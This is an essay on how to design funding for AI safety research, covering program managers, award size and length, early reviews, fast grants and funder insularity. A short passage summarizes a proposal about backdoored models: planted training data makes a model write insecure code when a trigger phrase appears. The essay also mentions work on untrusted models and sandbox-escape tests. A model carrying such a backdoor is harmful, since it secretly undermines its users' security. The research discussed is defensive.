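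A program manager who is an expert in the field can judge whether a third data point means anything, and leading researchers will return their calls. But experts can also be too close to a field. NSF managers come from the disciplines they fund, and Piore and colleagues argue that these managers seldom overrule cautious panels because they share the panels' preferences. One researcher who had served on those panels said the panels were perfectly capable of identifying risky, original work if the NSF asked them to, so the agency's instructions may matter as much as who chooses the projects.

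An outsider has no former colleagues to favor and no theory to defend, but needs time to learn the field and depends on others to explain it. Elliott was partly an outsider, since he ran AI programs without having taken a computer science course. He admits he did not foresee how fast language models would improve, though he says most people didn't either.

A program manager's stake in AI safety can be a belief as well as a job or company shares. An expert without an opinion would be hard to find and might not be much use. Hiring two or three managers who expect different dangers would protect the field better than searching for a neutral one. One could come from a neighboring subject such as computer security, where people have long experience testing defenses against attackers and may have fewer ties to AI safety groups.

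When an ARPA-E manager has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a substitute handles it. That works for occasional conflicts, but a manager with ties to half the applicants would have to hand over half the program.

### How long a manager should stay

DARPA managers stay four or five years on average, and ARPA-E managers have three-year terms. Neither agency offers them a lifetime career, so they gain little from a record of safe choices. Short terms also bring in people who know the latest work, which is a strong argument for them in a field that changes as fast as AI safety.

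The drawback is turnover, and DARPA relies on outside consulting firms to make up for it. Their staff train new managers and advise them on their programs, and some have worked with the agency for many years. Piore and colleagues concluded that much of DARPA's flexibility is therefore an illusion. A new AI safety funder would start without such firms, and if it hired any, it would need to check their ties as carefully as its managers'.

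Career officials offer another kind of continuity. About half of the NSF's managers are permanent civil servants, and their contacts across the government help them find money elsewhere for researchers they can't fund themselves. A safety funder could hire managers for terms of four or five years and keep a small permanent staff who know why it started each project. A three-year term is probably too short if the manager needs half of it to design a program.

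### The power to pick, change and end projects

Piore and colleagues write that a DARPA manager alone decides which proposals to fund, but Elliott had to present his choices to his office's leaders for approval. In practice, the manager seems to choose and a superior can object. That arrangement can stop an obviously bad or self-interested award without requiring a committee to decide every one.

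The power to change a project matters most when technology moves quickly. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causes and effects from text. When large language models improved, he replaced nearly all of it with a language model that had some extra training. On the first attempt, the new model worked as well as the old software, and in some cases better. A manager who could only pick projects would have had to keep the old software until the project ended. ARPA-E changes projects more gradually. Its finished projects were planned to last 2.2 years on average but ran for 2.7, and their average budget grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

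But researchers do not have the freedom that trust-based funding is meant to give them if a manager can redirect them at any time. A manager could suggest changes to researchers chosen on their record and let them decide. Closer control makes more sense when several groups are building parts of one system, as in Elliott's team-coaching program.

A manager who can end projects can start several and keep the best. In 2006 DARPA began a program to link parts of computer chips with light instead of wires. It paid four or five lead contractors for the first phase and four for the second, then gave the whole $44 million third phase to Sun Microsystems in 2008. The contractors had to build working devices, so DARPA could compare concrete results.

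Few AI safety projects offer such a clear test. A group that fears losing its funding may also avoid experiments that could show its method failing, although the field badly needs to know about those failures. A manager should be able to stop work that has stalled or rests on a clear mistake. If the group kept enough money to finish its analysis and publish, it would have less to lose by reporting a bad result.

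### Hiring for AI safety

DARPA can pay its managers outside the civil service scale, but Piore and colleagues found that it couldn't quite match private-sector pay. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than government agencies do, so the gap is much wider in AI safety. Some people will accept less for an interesting job. Every former DARPA manager whom Piore and colleagues interviewed considered the job a high point of their career, and Roberts believed that large budgets attracted good managers. A foundation can also pay more than a government agency, though few could match the shares that AI companies offer.

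Higher pay would not solve the shortage of independent experts, because many of the field's researchers work for AI companies, depend on them for access to models, or hope to work there later. Former employees who still own shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affect the company.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a way to widen the pool of program managers. The paper is about secret tampering with AI models, such as planting training data that makes a model write insecure code when its prompt contains a trigger phrase. They want ARPA agencies to recruit three managers to run programs on detecting tampering, securing the facilities where companies build models, and getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. To attract candidates, they suggest opening an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and letting some managers work one or two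 days a week while keeping their main jobs. Companies would also lend researchers to ARPA projects for 6 to 12 months, and the researchers would keep their ties to their employers.

The Bay Area office is the easiest of these ideas to support. It would bring in people who can't move to Washington, and it would not by itself give them a second employer.

Part-time managers are harder to justify. One or two days a week for three years is roughly seven to fourteen months of full-time work. DARPA managers often spend a year or more exploring a subject before they ask for proposals, so a part-time manager could use up most of a term before making an award. Elliott's schedule of site visits and calls would be impossible. A part-time post could suit a university researcher who looks for promising people and makes a few small grants, but not someone running a program with a dozen groups.

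The conflicts of interest would be serious if a program manager's main job were at an AI company. Suppose an engineer at a leading developer spends two days a week running the program on untrusted models. The engineer would read rivals' unpublished ideas and choose who gets paid to look for weaknesses in the employer's products. Even an honest engineer might favor the monitoring method their company already uses because they know it best. Banerjee and Aarne set out no conflict-of-interest rules for these posts.

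The NSF is an imperfect precedent for hiring program managers on leave from AI companies. About half of its managers are on leave from universities, which often keep paying them. But there are hundreds of universities, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. NSF managers also usually follow a panel's ranking, whereas an ARPA manager has much more personal control over the money.

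Lending company researchers is more promising, because Banerjee and Aarne propose that they work on projects and do not say they should choose the awards. These researchers know how companies train models, which outsiders often have to guess. They could help design realistic tests and arrange access to models, and they could say whether a defense would survive in a working system. But they might steer a project away from questions that would embarrass their employers, so a full-time manager with no current company job should decide what to fund and which questions to ask.

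That leaves the funder looking for full-time managers among academics, people who have left companies, and experts from neighboring fields. Many will never have run a large program, but DARPA has often hired academics with no management experience. Elliott is working with Ben Reinhardt of Speculative Technologies on Brains, a training and mentoring program for future ARPA managers that could help a safety funder prepare such people.

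## Setting the size and length of awards

A program manager with a fixed budget has to settle how many groups to fund, how much to give each one, and for how long. Changing any one of these limits the others:

budget = groups × yearly cost × years

With $100 million, a manager could fund 20 groups at $1 million a year for five years. At $2 million a year per group, the same budget would fund 10 groups for five years or 20 groups for two and a half. IPTO could afford large awards with long commitments because it funded only a dozen or so groups.

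Setting aside the full cost of a multi-year award in its first year leaves less money for other awards that year. NIH usually pays a four-year, $2 million grant one year at a time, so $2 million can cover a year of four such grants. ACT for NIH (2026), a one-page brief from a campaign for medical research funding, objects to a policy of setting aside all four years' money in the first year, under which the same $2 million covers only one grant. ACT for NIH (2025) reports that the National Cancer Institute made about 400 awards in fiscal 2025 instead of an expected 700.

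An agency that switches to paying for grants up front can make fewer new ones, but this loss should be mostly temporary. Suppose an agency spends $200 million a year on 400 grants of $500,000 a year, and replaces 100 of them annually. If it starts paying for new four-year grants up front, it still owes $150 million on 300 old grants, so it can afford only 25 new ones the first year. It can afford 50 the next year, then 75, then 100 again. After the switch, a budget cut the following year can no longer stop work that has already begun. A new AI safety funder would avoid the dip because it has no old grants to pay off, but it would start with fewer groups than if it paid yearly.

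### What HHMI's long awards achieved

The best evidence for long awards comes from biology. In the 1990s, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) typically appointed scientists for five years and renewed most of them at least once. The typical NIH grant lasted three years, covered a defined project, and ended if it wasn't renewed. HHMI has since lengthened its awards to seven years.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no information on the runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, and the winners still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories.

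Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had already published more highly cited papers than the prizewinners. The economists therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from publications, NIH funding, career age, sex, type of laboratory and similar facts, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's choices. A prizewinner with a 50% chance of appointment counted as one person, and one with a 10% chance as a ninth of a person. The economists dropped 4 HHMI scientists who were too accomplished to have a counterpart and 45 prizewinners who had almost no chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which cancels out any fixed difference in talent.

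By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%. Output rose by 55% for papers among the 5% most cited in the life sciences and by 97% for the top 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. We would expect more of these failures if the award made scientists take more risks, and they are harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked stars.

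The result on failures is weaker than the one on successes. The economists could not use the before-and-after comparison for it, and the raw averages are just under 3.5 such papers per scientist in both groups. The gap appears only after they adjust for other differences.

The economists' method also can't rule out that HHMI's judges spotted people who were about to try something new anyway. Weighting corrects only for what the economists could measure, and the before-and-after comparison corrects only for differences that stay constant. Such selection is a little less likely because universities nominate the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply. Talented students may also have chosen HHMI laboratories.

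Even if the appointments caused the gains, the length of the award may not have been the reason. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, more freedom to change direction and better feedback, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH scientists. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, a critical essay on longer funding, also objects that nobody can tell whether the money or the time caused the gains. The economists themselves doubt how far HHMI's system could expand, because it picks only exceptional scientists and takes a lot of senior reviewers' time.

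In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) separated the effects of a grant's length and size by asking a national sample of American professors how they would use hypothetical grants that varied randomly in both. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for an extra year to spend the rest.

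These answers concerned hypothetical funding, and one more year on an ordinary grant is not the same as HHMI's renewable support. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, a Springer Nature post, quotes a different analysis of grant data, in which a project's length predicted its results at least as well as its funding did. But reviewers may give longer awards to projects that were stronger to begin with. Myers and Tham's finding on tenure suggests caution in AI safety, where many researchers work outside universities without permanent posts. A five-year award may not encourage them to take risks if they will be out of a job when it ends.

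### Whether larger awards produce proportionally more

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They assumed that a researcher's output follows a simple curve:

output = a × funding^b

If b, the exponent relating output to funding, is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the output, so a funder gets more by splitting the money between researchers. For the number of papers in animal biology, b was 0.40, so researchers with twice the money published only about 32% more. Across the three fields, two researchers with half the money each produced 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with all of it. Researchers whose grants grew over time did not reliably publish more.

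But funding explained at most 28% of the differences in output between researchers, and all the grants were far below $700,000 a year. Larger grants seem to follow a similar pattern up to a point. *Research groups*, a study of how large laboratories should be, cites a 2010 analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, which found that a laboratory's output rose with its NIH funding until about $750,000 a year (over $1 million in today's prices) and then fell.

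*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers, 24 of which measured how grant size relates to results. Most of the 24 found that returns level off or shrink above a threshold that varies by field and country. Nearly half of the 92 papers covered medicine, and none of this research settles cause and effect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the studies are not randomized trials and rely on questionable measures such as citations.

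The main argument for large awards is that some research, including parts of AI safety, can't start without expensive equipment or a certain number of people. If an experiment needs $600,000 of computing power, neither of two groups with $300,000 each can complete it. Theoretical work and tests that only require sending questions to a model cost much less. The evidence on size therefore favors setting each award close to what the planned research needs, and funding another group before giving an existing one a second or third million dollars.

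Funders have to deliberately offer awards of different sizes. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that when a funder names a maximum, nearly every applicant asks for close to it. They suggest offering two kinds of grant in the same competition, one at the present maximum and one at half of it or less, with the money split equally between the two kinds.

The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a current example of a program that makes large five-year awards. It pays for basic research by teams from several universities. For fiscal 2026, it chose 20 teams to share $150 million over five years, according to ExecutiveGov. That is an average of $7.5 million per team, or $1.5 million a year. One team, which studies materials for hypersonic flight, includes researchers from six universities. If it received the average award and divided it equally, each university would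 have $250,000 a year.

MURI's awards have hardly grown. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* reports that 26 teams shared $185 million, or about $7.1 million each. An average IPTO contract, roughly $10 million in today's prices, was larger than a whole five-year MURI award.

MURI also trusts its teams less than IPTO did. The military chooses the subjects, and expert reviewers cut this year's 451 short papers to 74 full proposals before picking the winners. Later payments depend on the team's progress and on Congress providing the money. An AI safety funder could copy the size and length of MURI's awards without these controls.

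### A check after one year

Starting many groups and keeping the best works only if an early check can tell good groups from bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a funder starts 20 groups at $1 million a year each, and 4 of them are good, but it doesn't know which. After a year, it runs a check that keeps 80% of the good groups and 20% of the others. On average, 3.2 good groups and 3.2 others remain, so half of the remaining groups are good, up from a fifth at the start.

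The first year costs $20 million, and funding 6.4 groups for four more years costs $25.6 million, for a total of $45.6 million. If the funder had given five-year awards from the start, the same money could have funded only 9.1 groups, and about 1.8 of them would have been good.

Now suppose 2 of the 4 good groups have slow ideas and nothing to show after a year. The check drops those 2 and keeps the 2 fast ones, along with 3.2 of the groups that aren't good, so only 2 of the 5.2 remaining groups are good.

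| | The check works well | The check misses slow ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Groups kept after a year | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Good groups among them | 3.2 | 2 |
| Total cost | $45.6 million | $40.8 million |
| Good groups if the funder spent the same money on five-year awards at once | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The check still leaves the funder with slightly more good groups than five-year awards would. With these figures, five-year awards would do better on that count only if the check dropped more than about 60% of the good groups. But the check leaves the funder with no slow ideas, while five-year awards would leave it with about 0.8 fast groups and 0.8 slow ones. If a successful slow idea is worth 1.5 times as much as a successful fast one, five-year awards are the better choice.

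Real groups would also change their plans if they knew about a check after a year. Many would choose work that produces something within the year, so the check would discourage slow ideas as well as miss them. In an earlier model by Manso, one of the three economists who studied HHMI, people explore new approaches when they can fail early without penalty, gain from long-term success, and get prompt feedback. The funder may have to promise not to end an award after a poor start, even when ending it would look sensible at the time.

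An early check misses more in some fields than in others. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among grants from 2011, 2015 and 2020, those with more early papers also produced more in the long run, at both NSF and NIH. This supports early checks for ordinary research. But about half of the NSF grants produced most of their papers after the second year, and a paper count doesn't show whether an unusual idea worked.

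For three years after their appointments, HHMI's scientists had about the same output as the comparison group, and they pulled ahead only after four or five years, so they would have looked unremarkable at an early check. HHMI's first review allowed for this. Scientists described it as lax and focused more on whether they had taken on uncertain new projects than on results. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost theirs at the second. Publications affected the outcome only at the second review.

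A funder of AI safety research could use the same order. At the end of the first year, a manager would ask whether the group had hired people, gained access to the models it needed, and run an experiment that could have proved its idea wrong. If the group had done none of these, it would be fair to consider ending the award early, even if the idea needed years to produce results. Results would count from the third year, though work on defenses against current attacks could be judged on results much sooner.

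Waiting longer to check on groups costs more, but it can be worth the money. In the invented example, suppose a check after two years also finds slow ideas and is as accurate as the first check was meant to be. The total cost rises from $40.8 million to $59.2 million, and the number of good groups rises from 2 to 3.2. The extra $18.4 million adds 1.2 good groups, compared with about 0.7 if the funder spent it on new five-year awards.

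### Funding people, projects or institutes

An award's length doesn't have to depend on whether it funds a person or a project, though funders often equate funding people with long awards and funding projects with short ones. Nintil points out that a funder could pay a person for one year to do anything, or pay for a project for twenty years without asking for reports.

Project awards suit AI safety work whose product a funder can describe in advance, such as a new test for whether an agent can escape a sandbox or a repeat of an important experiment on newer models. Funders can defend these awards to outsiders more easily and need to trust an unknown applicant less. Project awards fit badly when researchers don't yet know which approach will work.

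In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it worked, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. He has written that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed. This is a success story, and we rarely hear about scientists who ignored the same advice and lost their laboratories.

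An award to a person makes this kind of switch legitimate. NIH's general medical sciences institute (NIGMS) already makes such awards. Its *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* supports an investigator's laboratory, usually for five years, and aims to give researchers more stability and flexibility. According to Myers and Tham, it offered researchers more time but less money. In AI safety, awards like this would suit experienced researchers working on questions that stay relevant from one model to the next.

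Judging people rather than proposals may disadvantage women. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a Canadian comparison in which panels that judged the scientist funded 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's, while panels that judged the proposed science funded both at the same rate. But women were more likely than similar men to win HHMI appointments. HHMI's judges looked for an important paper that a scientist had published without a former supervisor. Many AI safety researchers are too new to have one, so a funder would have less evidence for judging them than HHMI had.

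A whole institute is worth funding when several groups need the same costly resources, such as secure computers, engineers, or an agreement with a company for access to its models. Germany's Max Planck Society builds institutes around chosen directors and gives them a yearly sum without conditions, so they can plan far ahead. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, a study of NIH's own laboratories and the outside groups it funds, notes that an agency with its own laboratories can hire people to fit its goals and spare them from writing grant applications. An advantage of outside grants is that universities share the costs.

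For a new field, the drawback of an institute is its cost. An institute that costs $10 million a year for five years uses as much money as ten groups at $1 million a year each, and closing it would be much harder than ending one group's award. An AI safety funder could begin with people and projects and build an institute only after several of its groups had shown that they needed the same equipment or staff. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* argues against a uniform national rule because, although smaller teams may be more original on average, science also needs the steadier work that large teams do.

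### Ending an award

Early checks only help if a manager is willing to stop funding a group, and stopping suddenly is damaging. Students lose their pay halfway through a degree, engineers leave for companies, and the group may never publish what it learned. When the economists studied it, HHMI avoided this by paying scientists for two more years after ending their appointments, which gave them time to find other money without closing their laboratories. One of NIH's stated reasons for MIRA was to avoid cutting off laboratories abruptly.

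A safety funder could set the terms for ending an award when it makes the award. The manager would give notice several months before the regular funding stopped. The group would then have a smaller sum to pay students, finish experiments already under way, and publish its data and results, including failures. Paying this sum up front would protect the group if the funder ran short, a protection MURI's teams can't count on.

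These payments reduce the advantage of starting many groups and dropping most of them. Suppose each dropped group in the invented example gets another $500,000. When the check works well, the funder drops 13.6 groups, and the total rises from $45.6 million to $52.4 million. It still backs 3.2 good groups, compared with 2.1 if it had spent the same money on five-year awards. When the check misses slow ideas, the funder drops 14.8 groups and spends $48.2 million to back 2 good ones, almost exactly as many as five-year awards would have backed for the same money. A funder that doubts it can recognize good work after a year would do better to start fewer groups and promise them longer support.

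## Funding quickly with little paperwork

A researcher who needs $30,000 of computing time next month to test a newly released model can't wait for a carefully chosen five-year award. ARPA's computing office could act quickly because its officials often knew the researchers and had agreed on a project with them before anyone wrote the proposal. A funder that wants to move as quickly with researchers it doesn't know needs another reason to trust them. The best-known attempt to fund such researchers quickly is Fast Grants, a COVID-19 research program that an economist and a technology executive started in the first weeks of the pandemic.

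### How Fast Grants worked

Fortune (2023) reported that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with the program in a five-minute call in March 2020. They had found that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. About ten days later they opened applications through the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which already ran Emergent Ventures, a program that made quick grants outside medicine.

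Much of the money for Fast Grants came from rich individuals. *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, names Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey and Reid Hoffman among the donors, along with a few institutions such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), written for the magazine of the venture capital firm a16z, the founders recalled that several people gave a million dollars or more without speaking to them. Relatively few organizations contributed, perhaps because the project seemed a bit odd.

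Scientists could apply to Fast Grants for $10,000 to $500,000 on a form that took under 30 minutes, and were promised an answer within 48 hours. The main condition, according to University of Utah Health's *Fast Grants* (2020), a notice to its researchers, was that applicants already be working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. They also had to run their own laboratory or research program.

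The founders expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 serious ones within a week. Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, read them. At least three of them reviewed each application that was funded, but they did not have to agree, and one or two strong supporters could be enough. Proposal B, with its two enthusiasts and three doubters, would have had a good chance.

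Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours together, on more than 6,000 applications. That is four to eight minutes per application, so they must have rejected many after a very brief look. The founders admitted that they were trying to find promising projects quickly, not to be perfect or fair.

Fast Grants had made more than 100 grants worth over $18 million a little over two weeks after its founders had the idea, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020). Over the year it raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging roughly $190,000 each. It funded about one in 23 applications. It kept its 48-hour promise in the first round, but later rounds took up to two weeks, partly because reviewers looked harder at earlier results, and Emergent Ventures eventually advertised 14 days instead. Grantees had to post their papers publicly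 and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could redirect the money to any plausible COVID-19 research.

The founders put the usual wait for an NIH decision at 200 to 600 days. *Funding Delays Are Slowing Scientific Progress* (2023), an article from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the wait for the money at up to 20 months. This year has been worse, with NIH approving about 1,900 new grants from October to late March, fewer than half the usual number, according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). But the agency can move faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* points to RADx, NIH's pandemic program for developing coronavirus tests.

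### What the grantees reported

When the founders surveyed their grantees, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. A Yale team that had failed to get timely money from its own school of public health showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. But the founders thought it quite possible that most grantees would have found money eventually. They made the more modest and more believable estimate that some important work came about six months sooner.

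Of those who answered questions about their ordinary funding, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely. With that freedom, 81% would become more ambitious, 62% would work outside their usual field, and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

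These answers support giving researchers the freedom that trust-based funding offers, since they come from scientists who had already won support from other funders. But they describe what scientists wish to do, and the study of HHMI's scientists is a better guide to what researchers do with freedom because it counted their papers. The founders also did not report how many people answered, and they had recently given money to the people they surveyed.

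About 356 papers, some of them highly cited, had credited Fast Grants by the time its founders wrote about the program. But nobody followed the 5,700 or so rejected applications, so we have no comparison group and can't tell how many of the papers would have appeared anyway. Tracking the near misses would have taken little work, and some of them were probably as good as the winners because reviewers had so little time.

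The emergency also made quick decisions easier because everyone agreed on the problem and reviewers could judge a project by whether it might help within months. AI safety reviewers disagree about which dangers to expect, so they would have no such shared test.

Fast Grants also relied on earlier vetting by universities. Its grantees ran their own laboratories, and a large share worked at top-twenty institutions such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Reviewers could decide in minutes whether a project looked useful because a university had already spent years deciding that the person could do research. Many applicants in AI safety have not been through that vetting.

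### Where a fast program breaks down

A rapid program has to decide who may apply, collect short application forms, sort them, choose the winners and pay them. Each step can go wrong, and a delay at one can cancel the time saved at the others.

Strict eligibility rules save the most time but exclude newcomers. If an AI safety funder accepted only people who already ran a research group, it would miss most of the people for whom a small, quick grant matters. It could instead test ability by asking applicants for something they have already made, such as working code or a first result from a small model.

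The short form has become less useful since 2020. Fast Grants received little spam when people still had to write each application themselves. A chatbot can now produce a plausible research plan in seconds, and one person can send dozens. If Fast Grants had received 60,000 applications, the same reviewers would have had 24 to 48 seconds for each. A funder can ask for evidence that is harder to produce in bulk, or hold a ten-minute call with anyone who passes the first reading, though 200 calls would take one person most of a week.

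Reviewers in a hurry are also likely to rely on names they recognize. Fast Grants did not score applicants' institutions, yet the money went largely to famous ones. According to The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, it planned to advertise a second call to women and scientists of color and use 20 anonymous reviewers. Their anonymity protects them from pressure but does not stop them from favoring people they have heard of. An AI safety funder could have reviewers read the work sample before seeing the applicant's name, although in a small field they will sometimes guess whose work it is.

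Decisions slow down when the people making them have other jobs. Fast Grants could ask reviewers to work intensely for a short time during a pandemic, but a permanent program needs the same effort every month. A few difficult applications can also delay the simple ones if the same person handles both.

Funders have less control over payment than over any other step. Fast Grants promised to pay only as quickly as a university could receive the money, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020). It also capped overhead, meaning shared costs such as buildings and administration, at 10% of a grant, according to University of Guelph's *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. Many universities charge federal agencies much more, so a low cap can lead to negotiations over who covers the difference. Even after the money arrived, university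 ethics boards approved drug trials so slowly that very few of the US trials Fast Grants had funded took place. AI safety experiments rarely need an ethics board's approval, but a group may wait just as long for access to a model.

### Fast money for AI safety

For years the usual place to ask for a small, early grant was the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, a grantmaking program of the effective altruism movement. By EA Funds' count, it has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. Its managers mostly worked elsewhere and made grants part-time, on the idea that people who did safety work themselves would judge it better.

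The fund was sometimes quick. It reported a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, when it evaluated more than 1,000 applications. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and applicants complained that the fund missed its own deadlines. EA Funds has since admitted that some of its applicants "have waited too long for decisions," particularly where it was short of staff. The AI Safety Research Fund, a prospective rival, claims that some waits in the field averaged more than five months when applicants had been promised four weeks. Its figure is weak evidence, because it names no funder and was asking for donations at the time.

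The Long-Term Future Fund's uncertainty about its own income also caused delays. Its chair, Asya Bergal, put about 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold. In 2025 the fund went back to fixed rounds to give applicants more predictable dates. People with urgent needs could still use a fast track, but the fund warned them that their odds would be lower there. The lower odds discourage false claims of urgency but also penalize people who can't wait.

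The fund's managers announced this year that they were closing it. Its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they had other work they thought more valuable, and he also blamed legal complications. Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. These took far more time and created more risk for the charity that housed the fund, so he considered fewer of them. The most unusual small grants can therefore be the slowest to pay out, even when the decision to fund them is easy.

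EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and is hiring a second grantmaker. Its staff call quick, reliable answers a top priority but declined to promise a response time in weeks until they could meet it. They warned that replies would be slower at first and said they would publish figures in a report before the end of the year. An outside evaluation should follow in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 20 grants of $50,000.

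Regranting is meant to speed up funding decisions by giving a chosen person a budget to grant at their own discretion, without a committee. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a regranting program, places a very high priority on moving money quickly. Its staff had waited for grants themselves and had watched both Fast Grants and the FTX Future Fund, whose regranting program Asparouhova (2023) profiled. They argue that grantees who hear back a month sooner can often hire a month sooner.

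The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, has a similar arrangement called speculation grants. As of February 2025, about 40 people had budgets to make these grants, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The budgets totaled roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. These grantmakers take requests all year. SFF's main round is much slower. Manifund once waited about five months for a decision that brought it $90,000, though SFF was changing its procedures that year and earlier rounds had taken two or three months.

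Applicants must win a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so the quick grant also works as a first screening. This saves the main round's evaluators time, but they may never see an applicant whom none of the 40 people awarding speculation grants finds interesting. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, plans to drop this requirement in *Lightcone Commons*, a platform he launched this year to coordinate several donors. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend, or about $400,000 on a first round of $20 million, and charges donors another 3%. Giving applicants quick answers can also take a lot of work. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier program that used the same method of combining recommendations, took roughly eight months of staff time and paid five evaluators $20,000 each.

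Some 2026 calls state their deadlines in advance. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The application form should take under an hour for someone with a project in mind. Most of the work will be policy research, but the terms would suit technical work too.

| Program | Size of awards | Timing |
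|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | About $42,000 on average | In its early 2025 round, a decision promised within 44 days of the deadline and most payments within 74 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | No promise yet |
| Speculation grants | About $20 million shared among some 40 grantmakers | Requests all year |
| Lightcone Commons | $15 million to $25 million in the first round | A round about every three months |
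| Astralis Foundation's call | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million, about $10 million in all | First reply within four weeks, decision within eight |

Apart from the Long-Term Future Fund's record, most of these timings are plans or promises, and none is close to 48 hours. Eight weeks is reasonable for a $1 million award but slow for $20,000, so a funder that offers both should probably handle them separately.

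Companies can avoid part of the payment problem by giving computing time instead of cash. In August, the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for adjusting models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on models with published weights, including ways to build safeguards that survive later training. Credits require no salary contract, and universities can take little overhead from them. But they cover only experiments run on the company's service, so they don't replace independent funding.

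### Which needs can't wait

When a funder takes two months to decide, a three-month experiment takes five months, or 67% longer, but the same delay adds only about 3% to a five-year institute's timeline. If the experiment tests a current model, that model may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

A bad choice also wastes far less money when the grant is small, so a funder has little reason to spend months on each one. Before backing an institute, though, a funder needs time to interview the director, read earlier work, agree on access to models, and ask former members why they left.

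Computing credits are the easiest thing to fund quickly, because the amounts are small, the purpose is narrow, and the funder can stop the credits if nobody uses them. Fast funding also suits time-sensitive experiments, such as repeating a worrying result on a new model or studying a system before its developer withdraws it.

Another reason to decide quickly is that some researchers need a salary between jobs. A researcher whose fellowship ends in June may need $24,000 to keep working until a new job starts in September. If the answer comes in August, they may already have accepted a more secure job. EA Funds makes the same argument about people starting new organizations, for whom a first $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. The funder should still set an end date, since a string of three-month grants would leave someone as insecure as before.

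Longer projects gain less from fast funding, and large, long awards may reduce the pressure to hurry. In Myers and Tham's survey experiment, both longer and larger hypothetical grants made professors focus less on speed, which they take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for money. A funder that makes researchers compete often for small grants could encourage that racing even if it decides quickly.

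A funder can combine speed with careful review by making a small grant within days and taking several months to decide on a large one. If a promising group asked for a $5 million laboratory, the funder could immediately give it $50,000 to keep two engineers and start an experiment. The funder would then have some work to look at before deciding on the rest.

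## Preventing a small network from controlling the money

Fast decisions favor people a funder already knows, because a familiar applicant takes less time to check. If funders work this way for long enough, a small network can come to control a field's money. This can happen through insularity, capture or dependence on one donor. These have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

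Funding is insular when it keeps going to people who already know the funder or share its assumptions. This can happen without dishonesty when a manager asks trusted researchers whom to fund, they name people they have worked with, and those people win grants and later advise the manager. The universities that ARPA overlooked in the 1960s were outside such a circle.

A funder is captured when the people or companies who gain from its choices control those choices. Grantees can capture a funder by persuading it that their own topic is the most urgent. A company can do it by funding research on some questions and not others, even if it never asks a researcher to change a result.

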